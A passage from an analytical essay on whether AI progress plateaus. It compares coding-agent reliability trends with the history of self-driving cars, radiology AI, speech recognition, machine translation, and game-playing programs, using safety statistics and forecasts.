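As a crude check, the log-logistic curves fitted earlier to OpenAI's success rates for March and October imply that the 50% horizon in real work doubled in about five months. At that rate, five doublings would take a little over two years. The 80% horizon grew so slowly that one doubling would take roughly 20 months and five would take more than eight years. These rates rest on two dates and a changing mix of tasks, and the apparent standstill of 2025 is a reason not to trust a trend in the 80% horizon over only seven months. They still give some support to Naam's claim that the gap is widening, at least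 for users who need an agent to succeed most of the time.

### How soon would a plateau show?

If progress stopped tomorrow, the best new model after 3.6 months would have half the horizon that the trend predicts. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from about half the estimate to more than twice the estimate, so a single result that low could be due to chance. After seven months the shortfall would be fourfold, which would be hard to attribute to chance. If progress instead slowed to a doubling every seven months, the shortfall would take about 15 months to become fourfold.

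Testers can shorten these delays by running old and new models on the same tasks. METR's intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but that choice affects all the models, so the uncertainty largely cancels out when testers compare them. The suite also needs many tasks that the best models still fail, with times from people who did them. Otherwise the trend line will flatten once models can do nearly all the tasks, as on any saturated test.

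A slow-nines plateau would show up elsewhere, as a failure rate that stops falling from one generation of models to the next on a large set of short, carefully checked tasks. To detect it in real work, companies would have to publish monthly success rates for fixed kinds of jobs, using the same method throughout. OpenAI comes closest to doing this, but it has already changed its method once.

Rising costs could be an earlier sign of a slowdown than any of these. If each doubling of the horizon needed more computing power and research effort than the last, a company could maintain the trend for a while by spending more, and its accounts would show the extra spending before the trend slowed. METR saw Anthropic's data of this kind, including records of its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms. Anthropic redacted parts of what METR wrote, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

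## What does the delay of self-driving cars show?

Karpathy's idea of a march of nines came from his work on self-driving cars, which seemed almost ready more than ten years ago and still serve only some cities. People who expect coding agents to plateau often cite that delay. Driverless taxis have now driven hundreds of millions of miles, so there is good evidence about what delayed them and whether they ever stopped improving.

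### From early demonstrations to 15 cities

In the interview with Patel, Karpathy traced the first self-driving demonstrations to the 1980s, including a truck from Carnegie Mellon University that drove itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014 he rode around Palo Alto in a car from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. Google had started the project in 2009, but Waymo didn't launch its public driverless taxi service until 2020, in Phoenix, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*.

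Several companies had planned for self-driving cars to arrive much earlier. In 2017 Uber pledged to buy "tens of thousands" of Volvo SUVs between 2019 and 2021 and make them autonomous, the journalist Ronan Glon reported. Uber gave up its self-driving unit before that period ended. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in April 2019 that the company would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service of its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024, a little over a year after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco.

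Waymo grew quickly. It went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025 (eWeek, *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*). In September 2026 it gave about 357,000 a week in California alone, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That month it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports a fleet of more than 4,000 cars in 15 American cities. In late October Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It plans to open in London, Munich and Singapore.

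Most of the evidence on safety concerns Waymo, because other operators have disclosed much less. American operators have to report their crashes but generally not their mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Tesla started a small robotaxi pilot in 2025, with safety staff in the cars. On his podcast, *AI Summer*, Lee said the three leading Chinese services are Apollo Go, WeRide and Pony. One of his guests, who had tried Apollo Go in China, found it far worse to ride in than Waymo.

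Even Waymo's cars sometimes need human help. A car that can't tell which lane to take, for example, can stop and ask a remote worker to choose. Some of these workers are in the Philippines, and Lee and Ball discuss in *AI Summer* how a US senator questioned a Waymo executive about them in early 2026. Karpathy suspects that companies have largely moved the human driver out of sight rather than removing them.

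### Why road tests couldn't settle it

Before letting the public ride, developers had to decide whether the cars were safe enough. In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how many miles of test driving that would take. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, a tester needs

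$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. This is the rule of three divided by the number of runs, with miles in place of runs. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

That is the best case, since it assumes that nobody dies. To measure the death rate to within 20%, a tester has to observe about $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths. If the cars are as safe as human drivers, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet, and it takes longer if the cars are safer. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

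Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes far fewer miles. At the reported human rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, just under four million miles without an injury would be enough. Fortune (2016) quoted RAND's more pessimistic remark that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. That distance is too short to compare death rates, but it could be enough for injuries, depending on how much safer the cars are. At the rates Waymo now reports, its cars would have about seven injury crashes in 10 million miles and human drivers would have about 38, a gap that chance could hardly explain.

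Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove self-driving cars safe by test driving alone before releasing them. Waymo judged each version of its software by other methods and started in limited areas. In effect, it did much of the measuring after release, collecting statistics as it carried paying passengers.

### What 271 million miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's safety data, which cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but the calculation requires those miles to be free of deaths, and Waymo's were not. *Data*, a news report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a death in September 2025 that is listed in the federal crash records. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell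 into the road, and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. If the RAND test allows one death, it requires about 435 million miles. The test also assumes that the driver never changes, but Waymo has repeatedly updated its software, so there is less evidence about the current version than the total suggests. The question therefore remains open for deaths.

The evidence on injuries is much better. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, which is 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The human figure includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report to the police. Without it, the reduction would be about 74%. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

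The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, independently studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the company's figure. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The results varied widely by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

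These results are strong evidence that the cars got past the demonstration stage. It is harder to tell whether they are still getting safer. The table combines Waymo's successive reports, with the earliest figures from EVMagz and later ones from Waymo and Waymo (2026). Each row includes all the miles in the rows above it.

| Miles without a driver | Reduction in crashes with serious injury or death | Reduction in crashes where an airbag opened |
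|---|---|---|
| 96 million | 91% | 79% |
| 170 million | 92% | 83% |
| 220 million | 94% | 82% |
| 271 million | 95% | 82% |

The apparent steady progress in the first column of reductions depends on very few crashes. The latest figures imply that Waymo's cars were in three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. If the count was already three at 170 million miles, as the percentages suggest, the improvement since then consists of driving another 100 million miles without a fourth. Cars that hadn't improved would have about a one in six chance of doing that. Some recent crashes may also be missing, because Waymo doesn't count a crash as serious until it has obtained the police report.

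The airbag figures have hardly moved, and the reduction in all injury crashes was 82% in each of the last three reports. Some of the remaining crashes are probably beyond the cars' control, which may help explain why the figures look like a plateau. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of only 48%. These 88 make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Another driver can hit a Waymo car from behind while it waits at a red light, so even if Waymo's cars drove perfectly, some injuries would remain. In the earlier formula for a ceiling, crashes caused by other drivers count as irreducible error.

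### A bet that came due in 2026

National Review reported that in 2010 the journalists Ryan Avent and Timothy B. Lee bet $500 on whether self-driving cars would be widely available to people without a driving licence by the time Avent's infant daughter turned 16 in 2026. Avent thought the cars would be ready by then and she would never need to learn to drive. Lee, who later wrote about METR's graph, doubted that consumers would get them before the 2030s.

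Lee gave two arguments unrelated to engineering. After a crash, the victim's family would sue a rich manufacturer instead of an ordinary driver, and a jury wouldn't care that the car was statistically safer. Regulators would be even more cautious than companies, because the public would blame them for a death in a car they had approved but not for the deaths that earlier approval could have prevented.

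The bet came due in March 2026, and Lee won, though by his own account he was right for the wrong reasons. Logistical challenges and a long tail of unusual situations slowed the cars more than regulation did, according to the description of the podcast episode in which he and Avent looked back on the bet.

Avent was clearly wrong about the date, though perhaps less wrong about the technology. Six months after he lost his bet, Waymo let teenagers from 13 to 17 ride alone in 50 square miles of Nashville through a parent's account, as it already did in Phoenix. A bet with a single deadline has the same result whether a technology has stalled or is only late. In another bet, described in Coding Horror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, the programmer Jeff Atwood wagers $10,000 for charity against fellow programmer John Carmack that no "Level 5" car will be commercially available in major cities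 by January 1, 2030. A Level 5 car can drive everywhere a person can, in all conditions. Waymo's cars are at Level 4, which means they drive themselves only in certain places and conditions.

### Why did it take so long?

A self-driving car has to be extremely reliable before it is useful without a human driver. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. A car that avoided injury crashes on 99.9% of miles would have about 265 times as many as a human driver. To match people, it would have to avoid injuries on about 99.9996% of miles (5.4 nines) and deaths on about 99.999999% (eight nines).

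Steady progress can take a long time to reach such a standard. Karpathy remembered Tesla gaining two or three nines in five years. At that pace, a car that starts at 90% reliability per mile would match human drivers on injuries after seven to 11 years, and on deaths after 12 to 17. Waymo took 11 years from the start of the project to a public service. The match is only suggestive, because Karpathy was describing another company and didn't define his nines per mile. Still, a constant pace with no plateau could have produced the delay, even if it looked to people waiting for a driverless car as if nothing was happening until the end.

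The same numbers explain why so many predicted dates for self-driving cars were wrong. A ten-mile ride without a failure isn't enough to rule out, at 95% confidence, that the car fails about once every four miles. A passenger who took such a ride in 2014 therefore couldn't tell whether the car's failure rate still had to fall by a factor of 10 or 10 million.

The long-tail explanation is about what engineers had to do to gain each nine. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, gives the most careful version in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He defines an edge case as anything the training data don't adequately cover, even if it is common in the world. It may also be a new combination of ordinary things. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, the car should stop and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole,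 the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign around. People, poles and stop signs are all common in the training data, but the car still has to tell the two situations apart.

Koopman thinks that there are too many such cases for developers to catch them all, and that training on a known case doesn't always fix it. He cites a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. In May 2026 Waymo suspended its freeway rides in Phoenix and other cities because of problems around construction sites. In 2023, less than a week after California let robotaxi companies expand in San Francisco, one of their cars got stuck in wet concrete, an edge case that Gary Marcus noted in Communications of the ACM.

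Some rare failures therefore do resist fixing. But self-driving cars have still become safer than human drivers on city streets, partly because they can often stop and request help when they can't handle a situation. Koopman argues that remote assistants make the present service possible, and that the industry has quietly given up on handling every rare case by machine. Remote help works only if the car detects that it needs it, and machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The remote worker then needs enough time and information to make a good decision. Koopman expects more trouble as fleets grow, for instance when a power cut makes hundreds of cars request help at once.

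Waymo's cars show no sign of doing worse in newer cities, at least for injuries. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Austin and 87% fewer in Atlanta, compared with 71% in Phoenix, where it has driven the longest. If each new city brought many unfamiliar dangers, the cars should do worse there, as the Tropico-R telephone exchange did when engineers installed it at new sites. The figures wouldn't include cars that block traffic or pass a school bus without hitting anyone.

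Safety also can't explain why there are still so few cars. In 2018 Waymo made deals for up to 62,000 minivans from Chrysler and up to 20,000 cars from Jaguar. Eight years later, with a crash record far better than that of human drivers, it has just over 4,000 vehicles. In 2025 Karpathy said this was because the service wasn't economical, given the cost of the cars, their operation and the people who support them. Hubbard's figures from California support this explanation, since Waymo now drives nearly half of its miles there without a passenger. The cars also keep to city roads that the company has mapped in advance, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026).

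Mapping and local preparation seem to be getting easier, however. On July 8, 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon begin driving without a person behind the wheel in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas. By September 2, Denver, San Diego and Tampa were open to the public. Waymo had already been testing there with staff on board, so preparation took longer than those eight weeks. But if every city needed as much work as the first, Waymo couldn't have opened three at once.

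The obstacles thus seem to have changed over time. Until about 2020, the cars had to learn to handle many rare situations to meet a very high standard. Since then, cost and logistics have probably limited their spread more than crashes have. Regulation mattered less than Lee expected, although California suspended Cruise's permit after the accident in San Francisco. Overconfident forecasts didn't delay the cars, but they make the result look like a failure.

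### Which plateau claim fits the record?

The capabilities of self-driving cars have not plateaued. Waymo started with test cars that had a person ready to take over, then launched a driverless service in one city, then expanded it to 15. In the year to June 2026 it drove about 175 million driverless miles, nearly twice as many as in all previous years combined. Karpathy, Koopman and Marcus have all stressed how far the cars still are from driving anywhere without help. They may well be right, but the cars can be far from that goal and still be improving.

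The delay fits the idea of slow nines much better. Each stage took years, and the rarest situations still cause trouble long after the first perfect rides. The stricter claim, that each further nine takes at least as long as the one before, remains unproven. Testing it would require failure rates for the same kind of driving over many years. Early figures are not comparable with recent ones, deaths are too rare to give reliable rates, and other drivers cause an unknown share of the injuries.

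The third claim, that people will always have to check the machine's work and that use will therefore stall, is half right so far. People still help, but instead of watching throughout every ride, they respond when the car sends a request. That change allowed the service to grow. Growth has been uneven. California had a slow summer before its record September. Waymo's cars were driving over 4 million miles a week at the time of the 170-million-mile report, and the five areas in its safety data averaged about the same in the spring of 2026. Those five areas leave out the newer cities, so the similar figures may only mean that the older markets were growing more slowly.

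### Is programming like driving?

Karpathy compares serious software with driving because failures in either can do great harm, and he calls the possible damage from software "almost unbounded". Demonstrations also mislead in both fields. Watching an agent build one working app is about as informative as taking one smooth drive around Palo Alto. Human help is easy to overlook in both fields as well. Remote workers keep robotaxis moving, and OpenAI's researchers often step in before their agents succeed at longer tasks.

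One difference between self-driving cars and programming tools is how much harm an ordinary failure does. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a former safety adviser to the US government points out that a language model may give you nonsense, but a self-driving car can kill you. Most bad code harms nobody if someone rejects it or restores the previous version, whereas a collision can't be undone. A car also has to decide in a fraction of a second, while a coding agent can usually wait for a test to finish.

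For this reason, coding agents are useful long before they are dependable. OpenAI's researchers benefit a lot from agents that fail at more than half of their longer tasks, whereas a taxi that failed to finish half of its trips would be worthless. Driver-assistance systems are also useful without being able to drive alone, but they save drivers little time because drivers still have to watch the road. A programmer can do something else while an agent works and review the result afterwards. Coding agents can therefore earn money before they are highly reliable, and their developers can use the income from each improvement to pay for the next.

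Software is also much easier to test than a self-driving car, because a company can run thousands of trials at once on copies of a program, which behave very much like the original. Car developers can use simulators, but these have to imitate pedestrians, weather and other drivers, and may get the rare cases wrong. Software trials also supply training data on demand, whereas a car company has to wait for an unusual event or invent one.

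These advantages shrink when nobody can check the result automatically, and they vanish when an agent acts directly on a live system, as Amazon's Kiro did. Attackers also search software for rare flaws, while hardly any drivers look for the rare situation that confuses a robotaxi. A fault that ordinary users would almost never trigger can therefore become a common cause of damage once one attacker finds it.

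A car's task also stays roughly the same from year to year, so engineers can work through its rare failures, whereas people give coding agents longer and stranger work as soon as the old work becomes easy, which brings new kinds of failure. For a fixed kind of job that a computer can check, agents should become more reliable much faster than cars did. But an agent that runs a bank's payment system without supervision would be in nearly the same position as a driverless car, because it would have to be extremely reliable from the first day and its developers would have trouble proving beforehand that it was.

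## What do radiology, speech recognition and translation show?

Self-driving cars are only one case, and people remember it because the cars were late. Radiology, speech recognition and machine translation also have long records and famous forecasts. In all three, the machines' performance and the fortunes of the people who did the work changed in quite different ways.

### Radiology: the forecast and the profession

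In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that within five years neural networks would interpret X-rays and other scans better than radiologists, though Inside Story quotes him adding that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction about machines from his advice about training radiologists.

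The advice to stop training radiologists was clearly bad, and a country that had followed it in 2016 would now be seriously short of them. A Yale study, covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, counted 34,328 practising radiologists in the United States in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, a slight increase per person. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that radiologists' average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* reports that Britain has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs and forecasts that 39% of current consultants will retire within ten years.

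The prediction about machines was early, but it has proved more accurate. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Most such tools do one task on one kind of scan, so a hospital would need dozens of them to cover a radiologist's ordinary daily work.

General-purpose models can attempt any scan, and they have improved quickly. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested five of them on 50 difficult cases. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly and the best model about 30%. Two months later a newer model reached 57%, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. In 2026 the laboratory that made the test released a second version with 200 cases, and the best models came close to the radiologists' accuracy, according to The Decoder's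 *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

The radiologists kept a clear lead on the new test's main score, which takes confidence into account. They scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model scored 758. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that was right on half the cases and fully confident on all of them would score zero. If it answered "I don't know" on the half it got wrong, it would score 1,000 and beat the radiologists without diagnosing any more cases correctly.

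### Why a good test score didn't carry over

A model's accuracy often falls when it moves to a hospital with different scanners and patients. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 86 algorithms, 81% of which did worse on outside data. In the six newer studies that the paper itself examines, the median loss was small, at about 0.03 in the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a healthy one.

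Even when the average loss is small, an individual loss can be serious. One tool for finding broken necks detected about 85% of fractures both in its original test and among older patients elsewhere. But the share of patients without fractures whom it correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients scanned have a fracture. The tool would find 17 in either setting, but its false alarms would rise from 59 to 294, so about 19 of every 20 alarms would be false. The second test included only 50 patients without fractures, so the true fall could be considerably smaller or larger.

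Developers can repair some of this damage. The imaging company SimonMed (2026) retrained a general model on more than 150,000 of its own chest X-ray examinations, and the share of lung nodules it detected rose from 62.6% to 80.8%, with a modest increase in false alarms. SimonMed was reporting on its own product, but the result suggests that many of the failures at a new site share a cause. The repair may still be slow to reach patients because, as Mousa explains, American regulators require a new approval for a retrained model.

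Other failures look harder to fix. In *ClinEdge* (2026), every system got the same third of 32 unusual cases wrong, and answered them as fluently as the rest. Checking one company's model against another's would have caught few of these errors. The test is small and deliberately difficult, so it doesn't measure how often such errors occur in everyday practice.

### Rules, liability and the rest of the job

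Better accuracy alone wouldn't have replaced radiologists. American regulators hold software that works without a doctor to a much higher standard than software that assists one, because an undetected fault could harm thousands of patients. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Some malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. Europe may be moving faster. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, says the company Vara gained certification in September to report normal breast scans in 32 countries without a radiologist, though certification doesn't show that hospitals use the tool this way.

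Radiologists also do much more than read scans. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time reading them, and the British census puts the figure at 48%. Hinton admitted in June 2026 that he had based his idea of the job on one former student who "didn't particularly like people" and only read scans, according to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). He also wrongly assumed that the number of scans would stay the same. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, according to Business Today's *AI job losses or new opportunities* (2026).

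The British figures show how much these two mistakes matter. If AI halved the time that consultants spend reading and reporting, it would save 24% of their working time. The country would then need 76% of the consultants it needs today, but it has only 68%. Complex imaging in England grew by 9% in the latest year. If all of the consultants' work grew at that rate, the extra work would use up the whole saving in just over three years. Even if reading and reporting took no time, the saving would be used up in less than eight years.

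So far, AI has not saved anything like that much time. Three quarters of British radiology departments use it, and 58% use it to help interpret images. Among those, 13% say it has reduced their workload, 15% say it has increased it, and the rest see no change. One radiologist complained that checking the AI slows down stroke reporting, because it is often wrong and the radiologist then has to explain why in the report. These answers cover a single year, and some departments had only just installed their tools.

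### Speech recognition: a plateau that ended

Of the three, only speech recognition had a long, well-measured plateau during or just before the neural-network era. Researchers score a system by its word error rate, the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number spoken. The standard test for conversation was Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers. Error rates on it fell from more than 40% in the mid-1990s to around 20% soon after 2000, then improved little for most of a decade.

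Forecasts about speech recognition have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. In 1997 Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, expected speech to become a standard way of using a computer within ten years. In 2010 the writer Robert Fortner argued in *Rest in Peas* that accuracy had stopped rising in 2001 and that more data and computing power were no longer helping. Within about a year, error rates began to fall steeply.

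The older systems described each short slice of sound with a mixture of bell curves. The new ones used a deep neural network to estimate which speech sound the slice belonged to, and at first kept most of the rest of the system. The table shows results on the same set of Switchboard calls. The first three rows come from *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), and the fourth from Microsoft's *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong and colleagues, 2016).

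| System | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Older method, 309 hours of training speech | 23.6% |
| Older method, 2,000 hours and extra processing | 17.1% |
| Neural network, 309 hours | 16.1% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% |

Giving the older method extra processing and more than six times as much data removed about a quarter of its errors. The neural network did slightly better without the added data or processing. Over the next five years or so, the error rate fell by almost two thirds. That was an improvement of only 0.44 nines, but it was enough to match the professional transcribers whom Microsoft tested.

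Fortner had described the flat curve correctly, but he mistook the limits of one method for the limits of the task. He could hardly have known better from the error rates alone, which would have looked the same if no better method had existed. Researchers had tried neural networks on speech since the 1980s, but the networks needed faster chips, more data and better training techniques to outperform the existing method. Lost funding may also have contributed to the stall, since an American defence programme that had paid for much of the work on telephone speech ended in the middle of the decade.

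The case supports the idea that new methods could end a plateau in coding agents, but it also suggests that they may take many years to do so. A company that promised investors in 2002 that speech recognition would soon match people would have waited about 14 years for that to happen.

### The speech that tests leave out

Speech recognition had matched human accuracy on Switchboard, but it still made far more errors on other recordings. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) ran recorded interviews through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers, compared with the 5.8% Microsoft had reported on Switchboard four years earlier. The researchers traced most of the gap between the two groups to the part of the systems that models sound, and suggested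 training on more varied speech.

Even the human benchmark was uncertain. Microsoft's transcribers got 5.9% of words wrong, while IBM found in 2017 that careful transcribers could reach 5.1%. Part of the error rate can't be eliminated, because people disagree about mumbled words.

Newer methods also introduced a new kind of error, invented text. In 2024 Koenecke and other researchers reported that OpenAI's Whisper had invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of the recordings they tested. An older system might turn a noisy recording into gibberish, which a reader would notice, but an invented sentence reads like something the speaker could have said. A hospital that uses such a system to transcribe consultations needs to worry more about these inventions than about the average word error rate.

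Speech recognition spread anyway, because most errors in dictation or captions do little harm. The number of American medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' recorded notes, fell by roughly half between the mid-2000s and the early 2020s, according to official counts. Speech recognition was only part of the reason, since hospitals also sent the work abroad and adopted electronic records. Still, transcriptionists fared much worse than radiologists. Most of a transcriptionist's work was turning speech into text, and a doctor could correct the result.

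### Machine translation: good enough for most texts

Translation has the oldest failed forecast of the three. In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, thought machines might handle important kinds of translation within three to five years. In 1966 a committee advising the US government found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and American funding collapsed. Systems useful to the general public arrived about three decades later.

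Neural networks also greatly improved translation. In 2016 Google reported that its new neural system made 60% fewer errors than its previous one on isolated, simple sentences. Two years later Microsoft announced that its system had matched human translators on Chinese news. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, then asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's output with human work. The translators preferred the human versions more strongly when they saw whole documents than when they saw single sentences. A translated sentence can be fine by itself but use a different name for a company than the previous sentence did.

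The remaining errors matter far more in some texts than in others. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) checked 400 translations of advice for patients going home. Overall, 82.5% kept the general meaning, but the rate ranged from 94% for Spanish to 55% for Armenian. One Armenian translation told patients to take an "anti-tank missile" for pain instead of ibuprofen. An error like that matters little on a menu, but a patient may not be able to tell that a more plausible one is wrong. In 2024 the US government issued a rule requiring health providers to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical texts.

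The number of interpreters and translators in the United States grew from roughly 50,000 in 2008 to more than 70,000 in the early 2020s, but there are signs that automation has hurt translators' pay and prospects. The economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared local job markets and found that translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimated that translators would have gained about 28,000 more new jobs between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in January 2024, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income, though people who have lost work are probably more likely to answer such a survey.

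Many translators now correct machine drafts for less per word than they would earn for translating the text themselves. AI is already partly substituting for translators, although Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap* lists translation among the fields where it isn't. The substitution is hard to see in a headcount that includes interpreters. Translators had less protection than radiologists because anyone is allowed to translate a hotel's website, and the hotel can decide that a few odd sentences don't matter.

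### Why disappointing cases come to mind

These cases are a biased sample. People remember Hinton's remark because it was so wrong, and few people write articles about forecasts that came true on schedule. If 20 out of 100 technologies stall for a decade, and commentators remember three quarters of the stalls but only one in 20 of the others, they will remember 15 technologies that stalled and four that didn't. Stalling will then seem to happen about 80% of the time, when the true rate is 20%.

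Chess and Go belong in the sample for this reason. In 1957 the computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted a computer chess champion within ten years. It took 40, but programs kept improving throughout and didn't stall just below the best players. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to an improved version in 1997. In Go, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players, five months later. Many experts had expected that to take another decade.

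Even in Go, rare failures were hard to fix. In 2023 researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. It found a way of encircling stones that KataGo misjudged, and a strong amateur who learned it won 14 games out of 15. In 2024 the researchers tested three kinds of defence, and newly trained attacking programs beat all of them. Ordinary opponents almost never reach such positions, so KataGo remains superhuman against them.

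The sample is also biased in the other direction. It contains technologies that eventually worked, because those that never did have no later progress to study. Some plateaus do last. For example, airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, mainly because flying faster uses too much fuel.

Progress has not so far stopped permanently in driving, radiology, speech, translation, chess or Go, but six cases are too few to establish how often technologies stop permanently. Even if these six had been drawn at random, the data would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with permanent stops in up to 39% of cases, since $1 - 0.05^{1/6} \approx 0.39$. They were not drawn at random, so the real uncertainty is greater.

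### Performance and adoption are different curves

The record of these technologies is confusing partly because people use trends in performance as evidence about adoption, and vice versa. Performance is how often a machine gets a fixed task right, and adoption is how many people use the machine or how much of the work it does.

AI tools can improve without being used more widely. Radiology models improved greatly on difficult cases between 2025 and 2026, but the rules on who may sign a report hardly changed. Wide use is also possible when a tool doesn't improve results. In 1998 American regulators approved software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, and Medicare later paid radiologists $7 extra per scan for using it. By 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. But in a study of 43 clinics that Mousa describes, the seven that adopted the software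 performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer.

Employment is a third curve, and it can rise or fall with either of the others. If a tool makes a service cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that workers stay busy. When one Canadian hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 98% more productive at reading CT scans within a year, and no radiologists lost their jobs. In the United States, the use of imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

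Programming already shows a similar gap. Arachne Mag cites a study of 100,000 developers by Demirer, Yang and Musolff (2026), in which coding agents raised coding activity by 180% but product releases by only 30%, with no appreciable effect on how much people used the apps. One explanation is a "productivity J-curve", in which companies spend time and money reorganising around a new technology before they gain from it. Arachne Mag thinks unreliability matters more, since people have to check what the agents produce. Companies may also have been short of good ideas and customers rather than code. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but under any of them, the small rise in releases is poor evidence that the agents have stopped improving.

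### The pattern that survives

Even with these cautions, all three cases show a modest pattern. Machines tended to do well on standard tests years before they could handle unfamiliar hospitals, accents or documents. Selection bias doesn't easily explain this, because the tests themselves left out much of the difficulty. Coding agents fit the pattern too, since they do worse in real work than on benchmarks.

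The harm an error can do seems to predict adoption better than the average error rate does. People used imperfect translation for menus and imperfect transcription for captions almost immediately, but kept relying on qualified people for medical texts and scans. Programming includes both low-stakes and high-stakes work. However, most programmers need no licence, and no public insurer requires a programmer to sign every change. Delays from rules and liability should therefore be shorter for most software than they were in radiology, but delays from unnoticed errors could be just as long.

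The pattern is weakest on how plateaus end. Speech recognition left a plateau when researchers changed the method, and translation made a similar jump, so a flat curve is poor evidence of a permanent limit. But no one in either field could have predicted from the curve when the plateau would end, and a laboratory whose coding agents stopped improving would have the same problem.
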